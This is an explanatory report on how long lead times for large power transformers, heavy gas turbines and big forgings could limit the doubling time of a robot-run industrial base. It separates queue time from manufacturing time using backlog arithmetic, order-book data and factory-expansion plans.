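# How Long Lead Times for Transformers, Turbines and Large Forgings Limit the Growth of an Automated Industrial Base

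## The question, and how to read a quoted lead time

Large power transformers, heavy-duty gas turbines and the biggest steel forgings are among the slowest industrial goods to buy. Buyers may wait years, and manufacturers add capacity slowly. An economy in which robots and AI systems did all the work would still need this equipment, so these waits could slow its growth. How much they would slow it depends on what the wait consists of. A quoted lead time, the time from order to delivery, does not show this by itself.

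### The equipment

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. Power stations use generator step-up transformers to raise their output to transmission voltage, because a line carrying the same power at ten times the voltage needs a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy to heat. Other transformers lower the voltage again near cities and factories. Large power transformers work on the transmission grid and are usually rated above about 100 megavolt-amperes, a measure of how much power they can pass. Without one, neither a new power plant nor a new steelworks can connect to the grid. Demand comes from aging equipment as well as growth. According to Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid*, many of the units now in service are aging beyond their intended lifespans.

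A heavy-duty gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft that drives a generator. The largest produce several hundred megawatts each, and many plants also use the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. Industry wants gas turbines because they supply power at any hour. Data-center developers are now buying them too, and Argus Media reported that more developers are building their own generation because connecting to the grid takes so long.

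A heavy forging is a very large steel part that a press shapes from a single ingot. Pressing makes the steel stronger and more uniform, and closes the voids that form as the ingot cools. This matters for generator and turbine rotors, which spin thousands of times a minute and can weigh well over a hundred tonnes. It also matters for the rings of a nuclear reactor vessel, which are forged in one piece to avoid a lengthwise weld. Steel mills, ships and large presses use heavy forgings too. The equipment is also interdependent, since turbines need forged rotors and forges need electricity supplied through transformers.

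### The argument for a floor on the doubling time

A self-expanding industrial base is a set of factories, machines, energy supply and robots that together can make more of themselves without human labor. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on the physical side of AI-driven growth, describes machines in many factories that make parts for one another, so the whole set can reproduce even if no single machine can copy itself. The usual measure of how fast such a base grows is its doubling time, which is about 0.69/g years for growth compounded continuously at rate g per year. A base growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one growing at 69% a year doubles in about one.

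The case for fast doubling starts from labor. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argued that the supply of workers has always been the limit on physical production, because a society can manufacture machines but not workers. Robots would remove that limit, and Binder estimated that output could then double roughly every year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considered doubling times of months for the robot population, assuming that factory construction time is not a bottleneck.

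People who expect a floor on the doubling time reject that assumption. Suppose that every unit of industrial output needs a certain amount of slow equipment, for instance one large transformer for every so many megawatts of factory load. The stock of transformers then grows by whatever the makers deliver, less the units that wear out:

growth rate of the stock = (yearly deliveries ÷ stock) − share of the stock retired each year

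Suppose a region has 1,000 large transformers, receives 60 a year and retires 20. Its stock grows by 4% a year, a rate at which it would double in about 17 years. Another million robots could put up factory buildings in weeks and staff every shift, but the region would still end the year with only 4% more transformers. Spare capacity might let output grow faster than the transformer stock for a while. Once the existing transformers are fully loaded, output can grow no faster than the stock, however plentiful everything else becomes.

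Jones and Tonetti modeled a general version of this in economics. They treated every task as essential to production, so that "even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite", and called the scarce tasks weak links. Forethought expects very fast growth eventually, but acknowledges that some type of physical capital could hold back the rest if nothing can replace it and its cost falls more slowly than that of robots as production grows.

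The logic is sound, so the dispute is about its premises. The argument requires that output needs the equipment in a fixed proportion, that no substitute can exist, and that robots cannot raise deliveries much. The last premise is the most contested, because robots could also build and staff transformer factories. A similar dispute arose in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first post in Binder's technical series. One reader suggested that doubling the output of advanced computer chips every year might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that such an economy can compensate for a longer lead time by making the sector bigger. The reader was not persuaded, and said everything would depend on whether huge spending can buy an enormous scale-up of a very complex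 industry with long lead times.

Binder's reply works if the delay is fixed. If every transformer takes three years to arrive and buyers double their orders each year, deliveries also double each year, three years behind. Growth is somewhat slower because resources sit idle in unfinished equipment, but supply can still double every year. The reader's worry, however, is that makers may be unable to double their deliveries every year. A long lead time doesn't prove that they can't. The floor argument therefore needs evidence of how fast capacity can grow, but most published figures are lead times.

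### Queue time, manufacturing time and expansion time

A lead time consists of queue time and manufacturing time. Queue time is the wait for a place in the factory's schedule. Manufacturing time covers designing, making, testing and delivering the unit, including any wait for components, so it can include time spent in a supplier's queue. The wait for components can be long. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports lead times of two years for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a conductor through a transformer's tank wall.

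Expansion time is the time from a maker's decision to add manufacturing capacity to the first deliveries from that capacity. It is not part of the lead time.

Confusing these quantities leads to bad forecasts. A three-year quote might mean 27 months in a queue followed by nine months of work, or three years of work with no queue. The first wait could shrink quickly after a new plant opened or orders fell. Only a faster process would shorten the second, even if makers had idle factories. Expansion time determines how soon a maker can add capacity to shorten a queue.

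### The backlog rule

A maker's backlog is everything that customers have ordered and not yet received. Each year, orders add to it and deliveries reduce it:

backlog at the end of the year = backlog at the start + orders − deliveries

If the maker serves customers in the order in which they came, someone who orders today has to wait for the whole existing backlog to leave the factory. This gives an estimate of the wait:

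lead time ≈ backlog ÷ yearly deliveries

Economists have used this ratio since the early 1960s. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, Time to Build, and the Business Cycle*, Meier (2020) applied it to US makers of capital goods from 1970 to 2016. Meier noted that the ratio equals the average wait only when sales are steady and orders ship first in, first out.

Some of the backlog is already on the factory floor. The number of units in production equals yearly deliveries multiplied by the manufacturing time in years. Taking those units out leaves the queue:

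queue time ≈ (backlog ÷ yearly deliveries) − manufacturing time

When a backlog amounts to many years of deliveries, the subtraction makes little difference, and queue time is roughly the backlog divided by yearly deliveries. If deliveries are steady, the queue grows whenever orders exceed deliveries and stays the same length when orders equal deliveries.

A hypothetical factory shows the size of the effect. It delivers 20 units a year and each takes nine months to make, so 15 are in production at any time. At first it has no queue. Then orders jump from 20 to 30 a year and stay there, while deliveries remain at 20.

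| | Backlog | In production | Waiting for a slot | Queue time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15 | 15 | 0 | none | 9 months |
| After 1 year | 25 | 15 | 10 | 6 months | 15 months |
| After 2 years | 35 | 15 | 20 | 12 months | 21 months |
| After 3 years | 45 | 15 | 30 | 18 months | 27 months |

In three years the backlog has grown by 30 units and the wait has grown by 18 months. The lead time has tripled, though each unit takes no longer to make than before.

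If orders now fall back to 20 a year, the lead time stays at 27 months indefinitely, because deliveries only keep pace with new orders and the queue stays at 30 units. If orders instead stay at 30 a year and an extension raises deliveries to 30, the same backlog of 45 units represents 18 months of deliveries, and the wait in the queue drops from 18 months to nine.

The effect of robots on this factory depends on what limits its output. Suppose they cut the manufacturing time from nine months to six. If the limit is a single test bay that can handle only 20 units a year, the buyer still waits 45 ÷ 20 years, or 27 months, and work on each unit starts later. If the limit is assembly space, with 15 bays that each hold a unit for nine months, cutting that to six months raises output from 20 to 30 units a year.

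Actual order books have swung much more sharply than the invented one. S&P Global reported that manufacturers booked 51 gigawatts (GW) of US orders for heavy-duty gas turbines in 2025, compared with an average of less than 10 GW a year over the previous two decades. Large swings in orders are normal for capital goods. In Meier's data, quarterly growth in new orders varied about three times as much as quarterly growth in sales, and the backlog absorbed the difference. The ratio can also rise when broken supply chains hold deliveries down, and Meier found that waits tended to be longest in recessions.

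A firm already at full capacity can hold its price and let extra orders lengthen the backlog, or raise its price until orders fall to what it can produce (Zarnowitz 1962, *Fluctuations of Demand, Delivery Periods, and Prices*). Across eight broad US industries between 1948 and 1958, those with the longest backlogs relative to shipments had the smallest price movements relative to changes in that ratio. Zarnowitz (1973), in *Unfilled Orders, Delivery Periods, and Price Changes*, added that many manufacturers in cyclical industries like a large backlog because it keeps the factory busy when orders drop. Cancelled orders are on the whole a smaller danger to them than unsold stock.

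The other way to shorten the queue is to add capacity, which transformer makers have been cautious about doing. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from a US government advisory council on infrastructure, attributes this caution partly to the industry's past booms and slumps. A long queue is therefore partly the result of commercial decisions. It shows that makers have not expanded as fast as demand, but they may have been able to.

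### How quoted lead times mislead

Published lead times for the same class of equipment can differ by a factor of three or more. Chopra and Boucher's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, written for the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gave an average of 120 weeks for transformers in 2024 and a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large ones. An executive at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy told Utility Dive that transmission-scale units take three to six years. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reported a survey average of 128 weeks for power transformers, but also cited Patrick Tarver, a dealer who offered a standard substation unit in 12 to 14 months and denied that any shortage exists.

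All of these figures could be accurate. Tarver counts from the customer's approval of the engineering drawings, whereas Schwartz, in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, another Wood Mackenzie analysis, counts from receipt of the order. The units also differ, and specialized designs take longest. Buyers differ too. Schwartz found that owners who share their plans with manufacturers years ahead have coped better with long lead times. Tarver also sells transformers and has an interest in quoting short lead times, and POWER Magazine considered the claim hard to check. Even if it is right, one unit in 12 months shows only that some factory had a free production slot. A fast-growing industrial base would need thousands of units, and a dealer's quote for one is poor evidence of how long those would take.

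A different error comes from counting slot reservations as firm orders. A slot reservation is a paid claim on a future place in the production schedule, which the buyer makes before placing a firm order. GE Vernova (2025), the largest gas turbine maker by orders in hand, reported the two separately for the first quarter of 2025, with 29 GW in backlog and another 21 GW of reservations "not yet in backlog". News reports often merge them. Jaffe (2026), writing for the energy-industry training company EUCI, described GE Vernova's orders as reaching 116 GW in the summer of 2026, while Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) specified that this figure combined backlog and reservations.

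Including reservations in the backlog rule makes a large difference to the result. A personal newsletter, *The Gas Turbine Boom Is Real, But the Bottleneck Is the Market* (2026), gave a breakdown for the first quarter of 2026. GE Vernova began with 40 GW of firm backlog, added 2 GW of new orders and 6 GW of converted reservations, and shipped 4 GW, ending at 44 GW. Reservations rose from 43 to 56 GW. At 4 GW a quarter, the firm backlog equals a little under three years of deliveries, or more than six years with reservations included.

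Either figure can mislead. Leaving reservations out understates the wait as long as they stand, because a newcomer cannot have a slot that someone else has paid to hold. Most signs so far suggest that buyers intend to follow through. GE Vernova converted another 10 GW of reservations to firm orders in the second quarter of 2026, and Siemens Energy told S&P Global that it aims to convert its own within six to 12 months on average. But a reservation commits the buyer to less than an order does, and some would lapse in a downturn. The rule also overstates the wait when a maker is expanding, because it divides by current deliveries. And a slot booked for 2030 may belong to a customer who does not need a turbine until then.

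Duplicate and precautionary orders inflate a backlog further, because a buyer who fears a long wait has reason to order early, order extra, or order from several makers and cancel later. There is little firm evidence of duplicate orders for turbines or large transformers. The nearest well-documented case is in grid connections. SemiAnalysis described developers filing speculative requests with several utilities at once, and noted that in mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW of new load, 68% of it from applicants who did not control the land. Examples of early buying are easier to find. Argus Media reported that the investment firm Engine No. 1 locked in about 4 GW of gas turbines, along with transformers, because it expected a backlog.

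Orders of this kind tend to be followed by cancellations or weaker demand. *The Monthly Metric* (2024), from the US Institute for Supply Management (ISM), attributed part of a fall in manufacturers' backlogs to companies working through what customers had over-ordered during the pandemic. Schwartz saw something similar with small pole-top transformers. Utilities stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023, then demand dropped and lead times began to ease. In the invented factory, if ten of the 30 waiting units were duplicates, cancelling them would immediately shorten the queue by six months.

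### The steps of the estimate

Estimating an effect on growth from a quoted lead time takes five steps, and their order matters. A forecaster who puts unadjusted quotes into a growth model treats a temporary queue as a permanent property of the equipment.

1. Measure the delay. This means separating queue time from manufacturing time for each kind of equipment, with reservations and firm orders counted apart.
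2. Find how fast capacity can grow. The relevant evidence is the expansion time of actual plants and how much each one adds to deliveries. If deliveries can keep up with orders, the queue does not lengthen and only a delay remains.
3. Remove what robots would shorten. Round-the-clock crews could speed up winding, machining and construction, but a large ingot still has to cool.
4. Allow for substitutes. An industrial base that can use several small units in place of a large one, or a power source that needs no turbine, is less exposed to the slow item.
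5. Compute the effect on growth. What remains enters a growth model as a production delay, the time between committing resources to a piece of equipment and the equipment starting to produce. The result depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow, since, as *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* points out, lags become more important at higher growth rates. The first doubling needs a calculation of its own. It starts from the equipment that exists today, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* finds that energy production is the slowest to double of the sectors critical for growth.

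## Measuring the delay for large power transformers

Designing, building and delivering a large power transformer takes roughly four to twelve months when the parts are at hand. Buyers in the United States have recently waited two and a half to four years. Most of the difference is queue time, either at the transformer factory or at the factories that supply its parts.

### From design to delivery

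The working parts of a transformer are a steel core and the copper coils, or windings, around the core's legs. Alternating current in one winding magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the other. A winding with ten times as many turns has ten times the voltage. The core and windings sit in a steel tank of oil, which insulates and cools them.

In *Response to Request for Information (RFI)* (2015), Siemens Government Technologies advised the US Department of Energy on a possible national reserve of spare transformers. It gave one to four months for engineering, two to five for manufacture and one to three for delivery, or four to 12 months in total. In *Reliable Manufacturing Process*, a training seminar from another manufacturer, the US company Prolec GE Waukesha, Vir (2024) put the typical production cycle at 20 to 80 days.

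Design comes first because almost every unit is custom work. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), factories build only about 1.3 transformers to each design. Engineers have to balance the cost of copper, steel and oil against the energy the unit will lose in service, and keep the unit within what the factory can handle and a railway can carry.

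The core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon alloy whose crystal grains line up in the rolling direction so that it carries a magnetic field efficiently. A solid core would waste energy through circulating currents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), part of the US Commerce Department, lists standard thicknesses of 0.23 and 0.27 millimeters for the high-permeability grades. At 0.27 millimeters, a stack half a meter thick contains more than 1,800 sheets. Computer-controlled machines cut the sheets, and workers stack them, keeping the gaps at the joints as small as possible.

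Workers make the windings by hand in clean, temperature-controlled rooms, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Report* (2022). The conductor they wind is a bundle of flat enameled copper strips that change places along its length to reduce losses. They put pressboard spacers between the windings so that oil can flow through. After pressing and drying the coils, they lower two to five onto each leg of the core and close the core with a top beam. Then they connect the leads and fit the tap changer, which adjusts the voltage ratio.

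By this stage, the paper and pressboard insulation has absorbed moisture from the air, which weakens it, so the factory dries the whole assembly in a vacuum oven. The oven usually heats the assembly with hot vapor, which works faster and more evenly than hot air. Vir aims for a moisture content below 0.5%. The tank must be ready before the drying ends, or the insulation will start to absorb moisture again.

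Once the assembly is in the tank, workers close the cover, attach the bushings and fill the tank with oil under vacuum. The unit has to stand for a time before high-voltage testing. Engineers then check the voltage ratio, power rating and impedance, and test whether the insulation withstands high voltage. Much of the earlier work is manual, and robots might speed it up, but drying and standing times depend on how fast heat, moisture and oil move through thick insulation.

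For transport, the crew takes off the radiators and bushings and drains the oil. The largest units weigh about 410 US tons, while a normal heavy rail load is about 100. They travel on Schnabel cars, which carry the load slung between two halves of the car. The U.S. Department of Energy counted only about 30 Schnabel cars in North America in 2014.

### Lead times since 2010

Buyers used to wait about as long as it takes to make a transformer. In 2010, waits averaged 5 to 12 months for US makers and 6 to 16 months for foreign ones, though they could reach 18 to 24 months when demand was high. In 2015, Siemens Government Technologies quoted 8 to 20 months, including the existing backlog.

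Lead times rose steeply after 2021. *Mind the gap*, a Wood Mackenzie analysis by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, gives survey averages up to the second quarter of 2025. For 2026, PwC analysts cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* found lead times of up to four years for high-capacity units.

| Date | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5–12 months (US makers), 6–16 months (foreign makers) | U.S. Department of Energy |
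| 2015 | 8–20 months | Siemens Government Technologies |
| 2021 | about 50 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | 120 weeks on average | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | about 150 weeks for power and generator step-up transformers | Schwartz |
| Early 2025 | 138 weeks for power transformers | Boucher and colleagues |
| Mid-2025 | 128 weeks for power transformers, 144 for generator step-up transformers | POWER Magazine |
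| 2026 | up to four years for high-capacity units | ESS News |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. Schwartz's average covers only the larger types, which may be why it is higher than the other 2024 figure. If so, average waits for large units peaked in 2024 and eased in the first half of 2025. The four-year figure for 2026 is weak evidence of a new rise because it is a maximum, and the longest waits in Chopra and Boucher's 2024 range were already 210 weeks, or about four years. Waits at individual plants can be even longer. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC) heard from one US factory in 2024 that new orders would take five years.

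### Demand, prices and the deficit

US demand for power transformers has grown 119% since 2019 and demand for generator step-up transformers 274%, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in POWER Magazine. Demand for step-up units grew faster because each new solar or wind farm needs one to connect to the transmission grid. Over the same period, the price of a power transformer rose 77% and that of a step-up unit 45%.

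Prices rose partly because steel and copper became more expensive and partly because transformers were scarce. Schwartz found that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020 and made up about 20% of a transformer's cost. Prices stayed high even after steel and copper prices had settled.

*Transformer troubles*, by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske, estimated that US supply of power transformers fell 30% short of demand in 2025. If supply matched demand in 2019, and demand is now 2.19 times as high with 70% of it met, then deliveries are roughly 1.5 times their 2019 level, which is growth of about 7% a year. The paper also estimated that imports provide 80% of US supply, so some of this growth may have come from US buyers outbidding buyers elsewhere, and world output could have grown more slowly.

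Waits have shortened more for some types of transformer than for others. In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait for power transformers fell by ten weeks, the largest improvement, while the wait for step-up units fell slightly. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* cites a report from early 2024 that orders for distribution transformers, the smaller units that serve streets and buildings, were taking two years, four times as long as before 2022. Waits for pole-top models had started to shorten by then, but waits for pad-mounted ones, which stand on the ground in steel cabinets, were still growing in mid-2025.

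Boucher and colleagues expect the shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030. This is partly because of new factories and partly because developers will need fewer transformers now that the US government has reduced its support for renewable energy. An automated industrial base could not count on a similar fall in demand.

### What the backlog rule implies

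The backlog rule gives an estimate of how far orders ran ahead of deliveries. Between 2021 and 2024 the average wait rose by 70 weeks, or about 1.35 years. If deliveries were flat, the backlog must have grown by 1.35 years' worth of deliveries in about three years:

orders in excess of deliveries ≈ 1.35 ÷ 3 ≈ 45% of deliveries

Customers ordered about 145 transformers for every 100 that factories delivered. If deliveries were growing by 7% a year, customers must have ordered about 156 for every 100 delivered, because at higher output the same waiting time means a larger backlog.

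The 30% deficit for 2025 gives a similar answer. If supply met 70% of demand, demand was 43% above supply. With flat deliveries, that excess would add about 22 weeks to the wait every year, but the average wait for power transformers was falling in mid-2025. Deliveries growing by more than about 17% a year could explain the fall. Another possible explanation is that much of the demand in Wood Mackenzie's estimate never became orders. A developer who postpones a project, or who refurbishes an old transformer as ESS News describes, adds to the deficit but not to manufacturers' backlogs.

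The 45% estimate is therefore reasonable for the boom years but unreliable for later years. It could be too high even for the boom years, because the rule attributes the whole increase in lead time to a longer queue of orders, when some of it may have come from longer waits for parts.

### Bushings, steel and factory equipment

High-voltage bushings, which makers customize for each transformer, are the clearest example of a part that now takes longer to get. In 2014 the U.S. Department of Energy reported that they often took up to five months to arrive, and its *Supply Chain E.O. 14017* (2021), a set of slides on grid equipment, still gave five months as the upper end. Patel reported that the wait had reached two years by September 2026.

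Making a bushing involves no step that would obviously take two years. For the most common type, a factory winds kraft paper around a metal conductor and inserts conducting layers at set distances to control the electric field. It dries this core under vacuum, slides it into a porcelain insulator, fills it with oil and seals it. If five months was enough for this in 2021, most of the two years is probably time spent in the bushing makers' order queues.

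Electrical steel is harder to produce. A mill melts scrap with silicon and other alloying elements, casts slabs, and reheats them to dissolve the compounds that later control grain growth. It then rolls the steel hot and cold, anneals it, and treats the surface with a laser. The high silicon content makes the metal prone to cracking, and mills lose about 7% of it during production. Only one company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes this steel in the United States. Chopra and Boucher traced the shortage to the pandemic, when steelmakers cut production because they expected transformer demand to fall. The price had doubled by 2024.

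A steel shortage need not delay each transformer the way a late bushing does, because a factory can stock steel coils before it knows which transformer will use them. Siemens Government Technologies recommended keeping critical materials on hand to cut lead times. But stocks cover only a temporary shortfall, so if transformer output is to double every year, electrical steel output has to double too. The same applies to the special copper conductor, which Thomas and colleagues called another potential bottleneck because few producers can meet the specifications.

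A transformer factory also needs heavy cranes, winding machines, vacuum ovens and a high-voltage test hall, and any of these could limit its output. Virginia Transformer's *Transforming Energy for America* describes three drying ovens for large units at the company's plant in Rincon, Georgia. If we assume that each oven holds one transformer for a week, the three could dry about 150 units a year, more than the 137 large power transformers that all US factories produced in 2019. On that assumption, the ovens do not limit this plant's output. Makers more often blame a lack of skilled workers. Thomas and colleagues reported that makers give labor shortages as a key reason for not raising output. Robots might remove that obstacle.

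### New factories

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion since 2023 to building and expanding transformer plants in North America. Most of the projects below come from a list in POWER Magazine. The higher figure for Charlotte is from ESS News.

| Maker and site | Cost | Planned result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | The largest US plant for large power transformers | 2028 |
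| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $150 million, later raised to $421 million | The company's first US plant for large power transformers | Early 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, Varennes, Quebec | CA$270 million | Nearly three times the output of large power transformers | — |
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | — | 30% more US output | 2026 |
| Virginia Transformer, Georgia | $40 million | 70% more output | — |
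| Hitachi Energy, Alamo, Tennessee | $106 million | More transformer components | — |

Hitachi Energy has since added a plant in Mississippi. Walton (2026) reported in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* that the plant will make units of 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes, so only the top of its range counts as large.

A single plant can supply only a small share of the market. Siemens Energy originally planned to make 24 transformers a year at Charlotte, rising to 57 at full capacity. The US bought about 750 large power transformers in 2019, before the boom, so 57 would have been less than 8% of demand even then. But the plants are cheap compared with the value of what they make. The nearly $2 billion of investment, which includes factories for small distribution transformers, is less than the roughly $2.6 billion US market for large power transformers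 in 2020 alone.

Fear of a slump therefore deters makers from building more plants more than the construction cost does. Chopra and Boucher wrote that a factory can take decades to break even, and that firms with full order books and high margins have little reason to take the risk. The previous expansion, in which four new or enlarged US plants opened between 2010 and 2013, shows why makers worry. Mitsubishi's plant in Memphis passed to Hyosung in 2019, and Efacec's in Georgia now belongs to Virginia Transformer. These sales don't prove that the original investments failed, but neither original owner kept its plant long enough to benefit from the present boom.

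### China and South Korea

Nearly all of these lead times are for US buyers. Comparable figures for China and South Korea are scarce, which matters because an automated industrial base might grow fastest where heavy industry is already largest. The Asia-Pacific region made up 39% of world sales of large power transformers in 2020, compared with 15% for North America. World demand that year was about 4,600 units of 61 megavolt-amperes or more.

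South Korean firms are major suppliers to the United States. By 2011 their exports were large enough for the US International Trade Commission to investigate, in an antidumping case, whether they were harming American manufacturers. Hyundai and Hyosung now also have US factories. Because imports provide 80% of US power transformers, the average US lead time is already a good indication of how busy foreign exporters are.

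The US lead time is much weaker evidence about Chinese supply. US tariffs raise the price of Chinese equipment, and rules on federal incentives discourage developers from using transformers with Chinese-linked parts, so free production slots in Chinese factories might not shorten a typical US buyer's wait. Utilities are also slow to change suppliers because they audit a new maker's factory and quality controls before letting it bid, which the U.S. Department of Energy found can take several years. The US lead time is therefore better evidence of the delay US buyers face under present rules than of what the world's factories could deliver.

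### How much of the wait is queue

Of the average lead time of 128 weeks, four to 12 months is work and the remaining 76 to 111 weeks, or 59% to 87%, is queue. The queue's share is 64% to 88% for a generator step-up transformer with a lead time of 144 weeks, and at least 75% for a four-year quote.

Buying practices support this. Some owners commit to orders years ahead and specify only general characteristics such as voltage and power rating. According to Schwartz, they then meet the manufacturer to confirm the details 16 weeks before production starts. They could not wait that long if the factory needed the intervening years to work on the unit. However, Schwartz was describing transformers of many sizes, and the largest probably need their final design earlier.

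The subtraction assumes that parts arrive on time, but bushings take about 104 weeks. A maker that orders them on the day it receives the transformer order must still finish, test and ship the unit after they arrive. Even a maker with no queue would therefore quote well over two years, not far below the 128-week average. Extra transformer factories would do little to shorten the wait until bushing makers expanded as well.

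Makers can avoid some of this delay by reserving bushings before they have a customer for them. Some factories seem to do this, if the dealer Patrick Tarver's quote of 12 to 14 months is right, because they couldn't meet that schedule if they had to wait two years for parts.

A growth model should therefore split the 128 weeks into four to 12 months for the work itself and a queue, which may be at the transformer maker, the bushing maker or both. The queue would disappear if all of them could expand as fast as orders grew, but the work would still take four to 12 months unless robots or standard designs shortened it. The lower end is more plausible for repeat orders, because using an existing design saves engineering time, as Siemens Government Technologies noted. An industrial base that needed thousands of transformers would have little reason to design each one from scratch.

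## Measuring the delay for gas turbines

A heavy-duty gas turbine seems to take up to two years to make when no other orders are ahead of it. In mid-2026, buyers were waiting from about three years to more than five. The longer waits are mostly time spent in the queue, as with transformers. The queue is easier to measure for turbines because three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, build most of the world's large units and publish the size of their order books.

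### Blades, rotor and assembly

The rotor carries compressor blades at one end and turbine blades at the other. Makers usually build it as a stack of forged discs bolted or welded together, so no single piece is as big as the one-piece rotor of the generator the turbine drives.

The turbine blades are the hardest parts to make. In the newest models, the gas leaves the burners at roughly 1,600°C, which is above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloy. The blades don't melt because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields their surface. Fixed blades called vanes, which sit between the rows of spinning blades and steer the gas, need similar protection.

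Foundries make both by investment casting. Workers mold a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels, inject wax around it, and dip the wax part in ceramic slurry until a thick shell has built up. They melt out the wax, fire the shell, and pour in molten alloy under vacuum. Once the metal is solid, they break off the shell and dissolve the core.

An ordinary casting solidifies as many small crystals, and at high temperature the metal slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Foundries therefore often grow each blade for the hottest rows of the turbine as a single crystal. A machine lowers the mold out of the furnace at a few millimeters a minute, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the base lets only one crystal grow into the blade. At three millimeters a minute, a blade 40 centimeters long takes a little over two hours.

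Heat treatment, X-ray inspection, machining and coating follow, but no step takes close to a year. A foundry's output depends on how many furnaces it has and how many castings pass inspection. Large blades are more likely to fail inspection, because thick metal cools slowly and defects have longer to form.

A few specialist companies make most of these castings, including Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They also supply jet engine makers. A jet engine is a gas turbine, and its blades need much the same alloys, furnaces and skills. Bobby Noble of the US research institute EPRI told POWER (2025) that airlines were now competing with power companies for parts. The competition is strongest for aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive generators. Noble added that turbines already in service also need replacement parts,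 so some castings maintain the existing fleet instead of enlarging it.

At the turbine factory, workers attach the blades to the rotor, balance it at high speed and lower it into the bottom half of the casing. Then they fit the combustors and the upper casing. Makers test new models at full load on special stands, but most later units first reach full load at the customer's site. Some designs are quicker to build. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company's F-class turbines, an older and smaller design than the H-class machines that data centers favor, are easier to make.

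### Manufacturing time without a queue

The best evidence on manufacturing time comes from the last period of weak demand. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that lead times were two years immediately after the pandemic and have since grown to five years or more (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Few customers were buying when lead times were two years. Richard Voorberg, president of Siemens Energy North America, recalled that gas turbines "were dead in 2022–2023". There should have been almost no queue, so two years should be close to the manufacturing time.

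Two years is more likely too high than too low, because supply chains were still recovering from the pandemic and Cavada was talking about new installations, which may include some work at the power plant. A maker that kept finished castings and forgings in stock could also deliver sooner than one that ordered them for each turbine. One to two years is a reasonable range for a growth model, although the lower end is a guess.

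On that range, an order with a five-year lead time waits in the queue for three to four years, or 60% to 80% of the total. An order with a three-year lead time waits for one to two years.

### The order books in mid-2026

The three order books that news reports often list side by side, at 116, 69 and 35 gigawatts (GW), are not directly comparable because only GE Vernova's figure includes slot reservations.

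| Maker | Firm orders | With reservations | Delivery dates quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 116 GW | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 90–100 GW expected by the end of September 2026 | about three years; 2030–2031 for US buyers |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | — | 2031–2034 |

Siemens Energy's own figures show that its 69 GW consists of firm orders. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) put the company's backlog at about 60 GW at the end of March. In the next three months the company booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW, according to Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026). Adding 15 to 60 and subtracting 6 gives 69, so the total includes no reservations. Siemens Energy therefore had more firm orders than GE Vernova, even though its headline figure was much smaller.

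Jaffe gives Mitsubishi's figure as 35 GW in one place and 32 GW in another, up from 23 GW in 2025. Even the lower figure is an increase of almost 40%.

GE Vernova's order book more than doubled in 15 months. The totals for June to December 2025 come from its third- and fourth-quarter results, and those for 2026 come from Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

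| End of | Firm orders (GW) | Reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| June 2025 | — | — | 55 |
| September 2025 | — | — | 62 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |

Reservations account for 42 of the 66 GW added because nearly all buyers now reserve first and order later. In the second quarter of 2026, the company converted 10 GW of reservations to firm orders and shipped 3 GW. Firm orders rose by 9 GW, so customers can have placed only about 2 GW of them directly. Reservations rose by 7 GW despite the conversions, so customers made about 17 GW of new ones.

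According to POWER, the reservation fees are essentially non-refundable deposits, so a buyer who drops out loses money. Even without the reservations, GE Vernova's firm orders would take 4.4 years to deliver at the second-quarter rate of 3 GW per quarter.

### Why a 2031 delivery date assumes expansion

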